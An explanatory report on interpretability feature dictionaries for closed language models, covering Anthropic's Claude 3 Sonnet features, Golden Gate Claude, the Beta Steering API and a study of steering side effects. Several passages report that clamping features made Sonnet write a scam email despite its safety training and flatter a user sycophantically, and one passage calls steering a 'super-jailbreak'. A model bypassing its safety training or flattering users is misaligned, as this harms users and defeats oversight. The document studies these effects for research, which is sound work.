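# Publishing the features of closed language models while withholding the dictionaries

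## What a feature dictionary contains and what a lab can publish from it

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI published web pages showing which texts activate millions of internal features of their language models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Neither company published the numbers used to compute those features, so readers could see the measurements but could not repeat them on new texts.

Both are closed models, meaning the companies keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private and outsiders can use the model only through a product or an API (an interface for other programs). The features come from a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the model's internal vectors.

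### Concepts as directions

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream's entries as input and adds its output back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The number of entries, called the model width and written D, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

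An interpreter learns little from the individual entries of such a vector. They have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The neurons inside the layers are a more promising unit, but many of them respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

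The alternative is to look for concepts as directions, which are patterns across all D entries. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the vector extends along its direction. Early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also argue for directions from the architecture, since most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, and linear arithmetic can pick out a direction in a single step.

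Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states it as f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. At most K of these strengths are above zero for any one input. The paper also proves that, if the features occur in enough combinations, a dictionary with fewer features that still describes every input exactly must use twice as many of them on some input. This is a reason to prefer one dictionary over another if the hypothesis holds exactly. It may not hold in a real model, and Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

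A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to each other, which seems far too few for everything a language model represents. Many more directions fit if they only have to be *nearly* at right angles. Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, but with some interference, so that one active feature looked like faint activity in the others. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

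Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k features are active at once, a width on the order of k² times the logarithm of the number of features is enough to store all the features and read them out linearly. So for a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. Their proof distinguishes the vector that represents a feature in the stream from the vector that reads it off. The two can point in different directions, as long as each feature's reading vector is nearly at right angles to the representing vectors of all the other features.

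### Encoder and decoder

Researchers can record only the vectors, so they have to work out the directions from them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, defines the two layers as follows.

f_i(x) = ReLU(W_enc,i · x + b_enc,i)

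x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) W_dec,i

The first line is the encoder. The vector x is the residual stream at one token, and W_enc,i is the list of feature i's D encoder weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The bias b_enc,i shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The output, f_i(x), is the feature activation, which measures how strongly feature i fires on this token.

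The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a direction W_dec,i, which is also a list of D numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, adds up the results, and adds a bias b_dec. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction, the autoencoder's approximation of x.

The dictionary is all of this together, encoder weights, decoder weights and both sets of biases. (Usage varies. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses "feature dictionary" for a single matrix whose rows are the features, and OpenAI's papers call the features "latents".)

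Training adjusts the numbers to keep both the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty low. The error is the squared distance between x and x̂, and the penalty grows with the total of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A coefficient sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to tell whether the trade-off is right. They also multiply each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector, both in the penalty and in the activations they report. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match. For the GPT-4 dictionary, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest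 to zero.

The autoencoder produces numbered features without being given a list of concepts. A person or another language model then looks at what a feature fires on and proposes a label.

### A dictionary with three features

A dictionary with three features for a model of width 2 is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, each feature has the same encoder and decoder direction, which is (1, 0) for feature 1, (0, 1) for feature 2 and (−0.6, −0.8) for feature 3. All three directions have length 1, so the adjustment for decoder length changes nothing. Each encoder bias is −0.5 and the decoder bias is zero. The dictionary has 17 numbers in total: six encoder weights, six decoder weights, three encoder biases and two decoder biases.

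Suppose the model's residual stream at some token is x = (2, 0.1).

- Feature 1: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so it fires at 1.5.
- Feature 2: 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into 0.
- Feature 3: −1.2 − 0.08 − 0.5 = −1.78, which also becomes 0.

Only feature 1 fires, so the reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0). The error, the part of x that the dictionary misses, is (0.5, 0.1).

Features 1 and 3 interfere when they are present together. If the model adds each at strength 2, the stream is (0.8, −1.6), and the encoder gives 0.3 for each feature, compared with 1.5 if either were present alone at that strength. The values are lower because the two directions partly cancel, which is why superposition relies on few features being active at the same time.

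Clamping means fixing a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model runs, and feature steering means using clamping to change what the model writes. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the stream into reconstruction and error, rebuild the reconstruction with the clamped value, add the original error back, and run the later layers on the result. In the toy case, clamping feature 2 to 3 gives a new reconstruction of (1.5, 3), and adding back the error (0.5, 0.1) gives (2.0, 3.1). Without the error, the later layers would receive (1.5, 3), which lacks whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

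Most of this arithmetic cancels. The final vector is x plus the feature's decoder direction multiplied by the difference between the clamped value and the feature's original activation, which here is (2, 0.1) + 3 × (0, 1). So someone who wants to clamp a single feature needs only that feature's encoder weights, encoder bias and decoder weights, which are five of the 17 numbers here, and the lab could keep the other features secret.

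Templeton and colleagues state clamped values as multiples of the highest activation seen on the training data, typically between −10 and 10. They found that interesting effects usually require going outside the observed range. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tends to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Negative values, which the encoder never outputs, push the stream away from the feature's direction.

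### Precision and recall

A label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" describes when a feature fires, and it can be wrong in two ways. The feature may fire when the concept is absent, which lowers precision (the share of the feature's firings on which the concept is present), or it may fail to fire when the concept is present, which lowers recall (the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature fires). Anthropic calls precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity".

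OpenAI's paper uses precision and recall the other way round, because Gao and colleagues score the explanation as a predictor of the feature. They discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", which an automated explanation had described as firing on "stop". If a sample contains 100 occurrences of "stop" and the feature fires on 20 of them and nowhere else, the feature has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20% as a detector of "stop". Under OpenAI's definitions, the explanation has a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%. From here on, this report uses the definitions in the previous paragraph.

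Precision and recall also require different data. To estimate precision, a researcher collects places where the feature fired and checks whether the concept is present. Estimating recall requires collecting examples of the concept, chosen independently of the feature, and running each one through the model and the encoder.

### The parts that can go out separately

Bricken and colleagues write that a good set of features would let researchers monitor a network for the activation of a given feature, change the network's behaviour in predictable ways, and design inputs that activate a feature. All three uses require a running model, so a published display of features can at most report the lab's results from trying them.

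Such a display, called a feature page, usually combines several items that a lab could also release separately. The label is a line of description. The example texts are passages on which the feature fires, with colouring to show the activation strength on each token. The choice of passages matters because the strongest examples alone make a feature look cleaner than a sample that also includes weak firings. Templeton and colleagues collected both sorts. Output effects include the next tokens that a feature makes more likely, or a pair of answers with and without clamping. They matter because, as Templeton and colleagues note, a feature could in principle respond to something very consistently and still have no function in the model. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published example texts and next-token effects for the features of 90 small dictionaries.

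A query service goes further by letting visitors submit their own text. The host runs the model and the encoder on its own machines and returns the activations. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, a hosted set of feature pages for a small OpenAI model with public weights, includes a function of this kind called "Search via Inference". Inference is not enabled for an older GPT-2 dictionary from December 2023, according to a notice on Neuronpedia, so visitors can browse features that have already been computed but cannot test a new sentence.

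| What the lab publishes | What an outsider can do with it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Search for a concept that the lab claims to have found | Any check of the claim |
| Example texts | Judge whether the passages have something in common | Seeing where in the passage the feature fired, and how strongly |
| Activation strengths on those texts | Estimate precision on the sample shown | Recall, and any other text |
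| Output effects | See what the feature did in the lab's own trials | Other prompts and other clamped values |
| Query service | Get activations on any text, and so estimate precision and recall | Steering, unless the service offers it, and any use after the host switches it off |
| Encoder weights alone | Turn residual stream vectors into activations, given such vectors | Reading text |
| Decoder weights alone | Compare feature directions and find near neighbours | Reading text, and steering |
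| Model weights alone | Compute the residual stream for any text, and train a new dictionary on it | The lab's own features |
| Model and encoder weights | Read the lab's features on any text | The reconstruction, and clamping |
| Model and decoder weights | Steer by adding a feature direction, and estimate activations indirectly | The lab's exact activations |
| Model and whole dictionary | Read, reconstruct, clamp, and measure the error | Nothing on this list |

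The estimate in the second-to-last row is possible because the activations are sparse. Someone who has the directions and a vector can search for a small set of features that adds up to the vector. Bricken and colleagues point out that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning no fast general method is known, though approximate methods exist. The answers may differ from those of the lab's encoder.

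Publishing only a dictionary's encoder and decoder weights does not let outsiders look inside the model, because the encoder takes the model's internal vectors as input, and only the model can produce those from a text. The documentation of SAELens, an open-source library for training and running sparse autoencoders, includes an example that loads a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model whose internal vectors have 2,304 entries. For vectors of that length, a dictionary with about 16,000 features contains roughly 75 million numbers. The example passes random vectors to the encoder and gets activations back, but they mean nothing because no text went in.

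An outsider also could not use the dictionary with a different model of the same width. As the rotation argument shows, two models can behave identically and still have streams that point in entirely different directions, so a dictionary fits only the model whose vectors it learned from. An API that returns only text does not supply those vectors either. Publishing a closed model's dictionary would therefore let outsiders study how the features lie relative to one another, and little else. Of the items in the table, only a query service would by itself let them measure a feature's recall while the company kept both the model and the dictionary private.

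## Claude 3 Sonnet: feature pages without the dictionary

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published labels, example texts, activation strengths and some output effects for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model. These appeared in the web version of the paper by Templeton and colleagues and on pages linked from it. The company did not publish encoder or decoder weights or provide a query service. Anthropic posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, and that version has no download of the dictionaries either.

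### Three dictionaries for one layer

The features belong to version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 4 March 2024 and still had in production when the paper came out. Templeton and colleagues recorded the model's residual stream halfway through its layers. They expected to find abstract concepts there, and a dictionary for the residual stream takes less compute to train because the stream has fewer entries than the neuron vectors inside the layers. The choice also reduces a problem they call cross-layer superposition, in which a model builds one feature out of pieces in several layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so at the halfway point it includes the pieces from earlier layers but not those from later ones.

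The team trained three dictionaries on this layer. Many features in the larger two were dead, meaning they never fired across a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

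In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. For the largest dictionary, that is fewer than one in 39,000 of its live features. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors.

Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To look for a concept's feature, they gave Sonnet a short prompt that named the concept, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

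Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the training data. The team tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, this is somewhat less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to be likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A dictionary can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining others. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and one for New York state would together pick out New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues think Sonnet probably has orders of magnitude more features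 than they found. They estimate that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

### What a feature page showed

Each feature's ID combines its dictionary and its number, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature is 34M/31164353. For most of the features it discusses, the paper prints a few short excerpts from the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly. Token colours range from white for no activation to orange for the strongest. Clicking on the ID opened a larger, random sample.

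For that sample, Templeton and colleagues split the range from zero to the feature's highest activation into bands of equal width and drew random texts from each band. Readers cannot tell from such a sample how common weak firings are. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, with 900 firings in the weakest of ten bands. If the concept is present in 10% of those 900 and in all the other 100, the feature's precision is 19%. On a page with the same number of examples from each band, the concept would be present in 91% of the examples.

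*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who had also worked on sparse autoencoders, asked Anthropic to print each band's share of the firings beside it. This would have taken little work, and readers could have used the shares to weight the bands and roughly estimate the precision of the whole feature.

The example texts came from The Pile, a public research dataset, without its "books3" part, and from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Anthropic did not use its internal training data for them. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on different text, which resembled parts of Sonnet's own training data, and used that text to measure each feature's maximum activation for steering. So when they report clamping a feature to five times its maximum, the strongest example on the feature's page may not show that maximum.

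Neither the public texts nor the dictionaries' training data contained any conversations in the "Human" and "Assistant" format that Anthropic uses to train Claude as a chatbot. This matters a lot for some features, such as 1M/80091, which fires especially reliably on prompts in that format but whose published examples come from job interviews, talk shows and video games. Templeton and colleagues suspect that it helps to represent Sonnet's assistant persona. When they clamped it to minus two times its maximum and asked Sonnet who it was, Sonnet answered that it was a person who was there to help. A reader with only the published examples would probably have called it a feature for scripted dialogue.

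Some features also came with pictures that Anthropic's staff had picked by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. Several features fired on images of their concept even though the dictionaries were trained only on text. The backdoor feature fires on discussions of hidden ways into a computer system and also on photographs of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. Since the pictures are not a random sample, they show that a feature can fire on images but not how precisely it does so.

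An appendix lists 90 more features that might matter for safety research, in eleven groups that range from software exploits to politics. Each feature has a one-line description. Claude wrote most of the descriptions, and the team wrote a few.

### Maps of neighbouring features

Templeton and colleagues also published interactive maps that place features with similar decoder directions near each other. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. One map can include features from all three dictionaries because they describe the same residual stream. The team then used UMAP, which flattens points from many dimensions into a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together.

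The map has features for Alcatraz and the Presidio around the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther out, and tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. The immunology feature has separate clusters nearby for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques, with legal immunity well away from the rest.

The maps also show how dictionaries of different sizes divide up the same subject. A single San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. Other features, such as a group about earthquakes, appear in the two larger dictionaries but have nothing similar nearby in the smallest.

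The map gives some information about the decoder weights, but nobody can recover a feature's decoder direction from its point on the map, because the point has only two coordinates and the direction has thousands.

### How many features a visitor could browse

The paper does not say how many feature displays were public. It names 90 features in the appendix and several dozen in the main text, and the map had further neighbourhoods to explore. The upper limit is the roughly 15 million live features in the three dictionaries, many of which describe overlapping concepts. An undated information sheet from Anthropic mentions "many millions of features", but this refers to what the research found inside Sonnet. The paper's list of contributions credits three people with scaling the feature displays to millions of features, without saying how many were public.

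The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests that the public map of features was incomplete. It examines whether a larger dictionary finds the same important features as a smaller one. Of the 90 features in the appendix to Anthropic's paper, 22 come from the 1M dictionary and 68 from the 34M dictionary. The post counts only seven of the 22 as having a related feature among the 68, and takes this as evidence that sparse autoencoders do not find a consistent set of features.

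A reader replied that the appendix was probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that the 34M dictionary contained counterparts for at least some of the others. The reader added that checking would require access to Anthropic's map browser, and therefore Anthropic's support. I think the reader is right about the count, because comparing two hand-picked lists cannot show that a feature is absent from a dictionary of 34 million. Anyone with the decoder weights could have settled the question by looking up the nearest neighbours of the 15 features.

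The release for Anthropic's one-layer model in October 2023 was more complete. The displays covered every feature of all 90 dictionaries and included each feature's next-token effects. Bricken and colleagues also showed all the features active on each token of 25 texts and put all 4,608 features of two dictionaries on one map. Next-token effects are easier to work out for a one-layer model because there are no later layers between the feature and the output. In Sonnet, a far larger model, half the layers come after the features, and the Sonnet paper reports output effects only for features that the team chose to test.

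### What Anthropic kept back

Besides the dictionaries, Anthropic withheld the model's size and the units on certain plots. It also used a simplified tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) in the paper, so the token boundaries in the coloured examples probably differ slightly from Sonnet's. Templeton and colleagues attribute these choices to Sonnet being proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons".

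Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size or width, so outsiders can only guess how large the dictionaries are. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* tried a width of about 12,000, assuming that Sonnet has the same architecture as OpenAI's GPT-3, and argued that the width was unlikely to exceed 30,000. A commenter thought that about 8,200 was closer. At that width, the 34M dictionary would have about 550 billion encoder and decoder weights, which would take up around a terabyte at two bytes each. At a width of 30,000, it would have about 2 trillion weights.

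Anthropic had a query service for its own staff. The paper's list of contributions mentions an inference server for the dictionaries, and interfaces that show which features fire on a given prompt or image and the effects of steering the model with them. These tools existed in May 2024, but Anthropic chose not to open them to the public with the paper.

Templeton and colleagues also withheld the link to one feature's example texts because they "contain rather unpleasant content". They found the feature by asking Sonnet how to synthesize methamphetamine and looking for the features that did most to make "cannot" the next word of its answer. The top feature fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. The appendix does include racist slurs, bomb-making and nerve agents, with a warning about hateful and violent texts.

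### Precision scores, and the missing recall scores

To measure precision, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, compare each feature's label with texts on which the feature fired. It gave each firing a score from 0 to 3:

- 0: the feature has nothing to do with the text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words.
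- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted words.

Opus scored about 1,000 firings for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The team chose these features because they were easy to interpret, and warned that the four did not represent the dictionaries. The team also checked some scores by hand. The scored texts came from the data used to train the dictionaries, which Anthropic did not publish, so an outsider could not have repeated the scoring even with access to Opus.

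Strong firings scored high for all four features. Weak ones scored lower, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and other bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* concluded from Anthropic's own chart that the median firing of this feature was irrelevant to the bridge. That is a serious problem if the label is supposed to cover everything the feature does. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little. They had found that setting small activations to zero can raise precision without adding much reconstruction error.

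This is a good reason to trust the label when the feature fires strongly, but it does not explain the weak firings. Templeton and colleagues list three possible explanations without choosing between them: the weak firings may encode low confidence, they may be interference between features that are not quite at right angles, or the label may be slightly wrong.

To assess typical features, "Scaling Monosemanticity" compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each from some of its activations, then used that explanation to predict activations it had not seen. On average, the predictions were significantly better for the features. The random features also scored higher than the neurons on the 0 to 3 scale.

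To check whether the features were just neurons in another form, the team calculated the correlation between a random subset of features in the 1M dictionary and every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is high, because in its simulation of unrelated features and neurons, the best match was below 0.02. Features do correlate with individual neurons far more strongly than chance would predict, but a correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in the feature's activation.

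Templeton and colleagues give no scores for recall. They write that it was more difficult to measure, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept in an unbiased way. They add that many features may stand for something narrower than the examples reveal, and such a feature would be right not to activate on some texts that fit its label. They did run a basic check on one feature. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. This is a good sign, but a sentence entirely about a famous bridge is an easier test than a passing mention or an abstract concept. Outsiders could not measure recall themselves because they did not have the encoder.

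### What happened when Anthropic turned features up and down

The tests of a code error feature, 1M/1013764, show how much interpreting a feature depends on being able to run new text. Templeton and colleagues wrote a short Python function for adding two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The feature fired on the mistake in Python, C and Scheme, but not on "turn rihgt" in English walking directions, which ruled out a general feature for typos. It also fired on a division by zero and on a function call with an invalid argument, neither of which contains a typo, so it wasn't a feature for typos in code either.

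The team then steered Sonnet by clamping the feature. When they gave it a correct version of the function and clamped the feature to three times its maximum, Sonnet produced an error message for an error that was not there. With the faulty version and the feature at minus five times its maximum, it gave the answer that the function would have returned without the mistake. When the team also added Python's prompt symbol (`>>>`), Sonnet rewrote the function correctly. They describe this last result as sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt.

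The feature for sycophantic praise, 1M/847723, gave a similar result in ordinary conversation. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet without steering pointed out that the saying was old and well known. With the feature at five times its maximum, Sonnet called the saying brilliant and the user an unmatched genius. Steering could also override Sonnet's safety training. With a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum, the model wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, though it otherwise refused requests of this type.

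The paper uses individual pairs of answers to show that the features can have these effects. It gives no success rates over many prompts, so a reader can't tell how reliably the features produce them.

Templeton and colleagues also compared feature steering with a simpler method. They took the model's average vector on one or two texts that contained a concept, subtracted its average vector on texts without the concept, and steered with the difference. Across seven cases, this worked about as well as feature steering in two and gave no useful result in five, including code errors and sycophancy. But they had picked the seven cases because feature steering worked in them, and they say the simpler method might do as well or better with more example texts.

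How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to how much it affects an answer. Templeton and colleagues had Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this lowered the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which is roughly the chain of facts a person would use. But the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength, and the California feature 97th. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, and the method gave less clear results on some other prompts.

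The best-known result involves the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When Anthropic set this feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A public demonstration built on the feature was online for 24 hours, according to *Golden Gate Claude*, a page on Anthropic's website.

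## Golden Gate Claude: one feature made available for a day

On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk to a Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. TestingCatalog's *Introducing Golden Gate Claude* gives that date for the announcement. The programmer Simon Willison tried the model for a blog post dated 24 May, and added a note when it disappeared about 24 hours after release. Anthropic also gives the period as 24 hours, so the model was online from 23 to 24 May.

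Visitors to claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, reached Golden Gate Claude by clicking a picture of the bridge. Anthropic said it wanted to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". Its announcement described some typical replies. The model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. It would write about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day when asked for a love story.

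Anthropic chose those examples, but Willison recorded others. He asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step was to let the fog roll in over the bridge. The reply was laid out like a recipe, with quantities and numbered steps, but it was unusable. A notice on the page warned users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

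### Turning up one feature in a live model

The announcement refers readers to the paper for the method. Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature at every token and keep the reconstruction error, so the later layers receive their usual input plus a large vector in the bridge feature's direction.

The bridge direction is added to the user's words as well as the model's own. When Willison asked about pretzels, each token of his question would have reached the later layers with that direction already added. Each mention of the bridge in the reply then strengthens the effect, because the model predicts the next word from all the text so far, as it normally would.

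Anthropic later described steering more simply, as adding a constant in the feature's direction. Clamping instead sets the feature to the same value on every token, so the two methods differ only where the feature is already active. Suppose the feature's highest observed activation is 1 and the clamp is set at 10. On a token about pretzels, where the feature is at 0, both methods raise it to 10. On a token in "Golden Gate Bridge", where it might be at 1, clamping adds only 9 to reach 10, while adding a constant 10 takes it to 11.

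Anthropic did not give the steering strength of the public version in its announcement and does not appear to have disclosed it since. Ten times the feature's maximum activation, as in the paper's example, is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic may have chosen a lower value to keep the conversation readable.

Golden Gate Claude used very little of the dictionary. If Sonnet's width is about 8,200, as one outside commenter guessed, clamping a single feature takes roughly 16,400 of the dictionary's 550 billion or so numbers. Anthropic could run the demonstration without showing users any of the numbers.

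### What a visitor controlled

Visitors chose what to type. Anthropic had already chosen the feature and its strength, and the page had no display of feature activations.

Visitors could still usefully compare Golden Gate Claude with the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, which was in production at the time, by putting the same questions to both. A few hundred questions would have shown how often the bridge came up when it was irrelevant, a kind of success rate that the paper lacks. That rate would have covered only one feature at one unknown strength. Visitors could not lower the strength to find where the bridge first appeared in the answers, or raise it to find where the text became incoherent. They also could not turn up the Alcatraz feature to see whether a neighbour on Anthropic's map had a similar effect.

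Some people wanted these controls. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), imagined sliders for brevity and humour, a sycophancy feature that users could set below zero, and game characters built from combinations of features. He also pointed out that this kind of access could serve as a "super-jailbreak", a way round a model's safety training. The paper's scam email example had given some grounds for that worry.

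In 2024 Anthropic offered some developers more control through a Beta Steering API. It invited applications through an online form and warned that it could not admit everyone. Successful applicants would get documentation, example code and the ability to steer "a subset of Claude's internal features". Depending on demand, they might also get a Slack channel for talking to the Anthropic team and other testers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* described the offer in similar terms.

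Applicants had to agree not to use the API in production systems or products for customers, and not to use steering to cause harm or to bypass what the form calls "Claude's ethical training". Anthropic could monitor what they did and withdraw access at any time, for any reason. It asked them to share what they built and told them their participation would not be confidential.

In principle, this was much better for research than the public demonstration. A developer could have taken a feature from the subset, run it on hundreds of prompts and counted the results. But Anthropic would still have decided which features were in the subset, and the form mentions no way to read activations. Without one, a tester could have learned how a feature changes Claude's answers but not when it fires, and so could not have measured its precision or recall. Anthropic does not appear to have announced how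 many developers it admitted or what became of the API.

### Anthropic's own test of side effects

The public demonstration and the paper's examples did not show how reliable steering is or what else it changes. In October 2024, Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering*, a study of these questions in Claude 3 Sonnet by Esin Durmus and colleagues. They chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, including some for age stereotypes, left-wing politics and neutrality, but not the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The study calls the dictionary a "34M parameter SAE", but this must mean the one with 34 million *features*, since most of the feature numbers it lists are too high for the two smaller dictionaries.

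The team steered each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests. MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers medical research, measured general ability. BBQ measured nine kinds of social bias, and the remaining questions asked for opinions on abortion and immigration. The team sampled ten answers per question to estimate how likely the model was to pick each option, so the results were somewhat noisy.

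Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to general ability. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, which was about the same for all 29 features. In the study's appendix, Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example with a feature for awareness of gender bias. They asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it produced several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it wrote one ending with "she" and added a comment about nursing as a historically female profession. At strength 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

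The study does not define its units and refers to the paper for details. If it uses the paper's units, which are multiples of a feature's highest activation, the Golden Gate example at ten times the maximum is well outside the safe range. A model steered that hard would probably have scored lower on MMLU than ordinary Sonnet. Willison's pretzel recipe is consistent with this, though it is only one reply.

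Within the safe range, many features had the expected effects. Raising the feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the model's anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the feature for left-wing politics reduced them by 47%. These seem to be percentage points, because the team also describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a decrease of 25%.

Other effects were hard to predict from the texts on which a feature fires. The anti-abortion feature raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, but a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed it by only 3.9. The gender bias feature raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, even though it does not necessarily fire on texts about age. Anthropic suggests that the model's answers may have focused so much on gender that the test counted them as more biased. This might explain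 the rise in the gender bias score but not the rise in the age bias score.

The most encouraging results came from features for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives, which lowered bias on all nine BBQ measures. At strength 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7% without reducing the model's accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature lowered accuracy somewhat.

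The labels in the study describe the texts that activate a feature, and the team found no inherent reason why these should match what the feature does when someone turns it up. Someone who read only the example texts on the anti-abortion feature's page would have had no reason to expect an effect on immigration, and would have needed to steer the model to find it.

The appendix also compares steering with plain instructions. The team wrote five prompts on abortion, from strongly in favour of abortion rights to strongly against, and five similar prompts on immigration. The share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83% across the abortion prompts, and the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 4.3% to 55.2% across the immigration prompts. Both ranges are wider than the changes reported for any single feature. Prompts had side effects too, since the share of anti-immigration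 answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45% across the abortion prompts. A stronger instruction did not always have a stronger effect. The "generally anti-abortion" prompt produced 83% anti-abortion answers, while the "strongly anti-abortion" prompt produced about 68%.

Durmus and colleagues conclude that neither steering nor prompting was clearly better. That seems right for such a small comparison, but it is a weak result for steering, because anyone can write a prompt, while only Anthropic could clamp Sonnet's features.

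### An Eiffel Tower model that anyone could inspect

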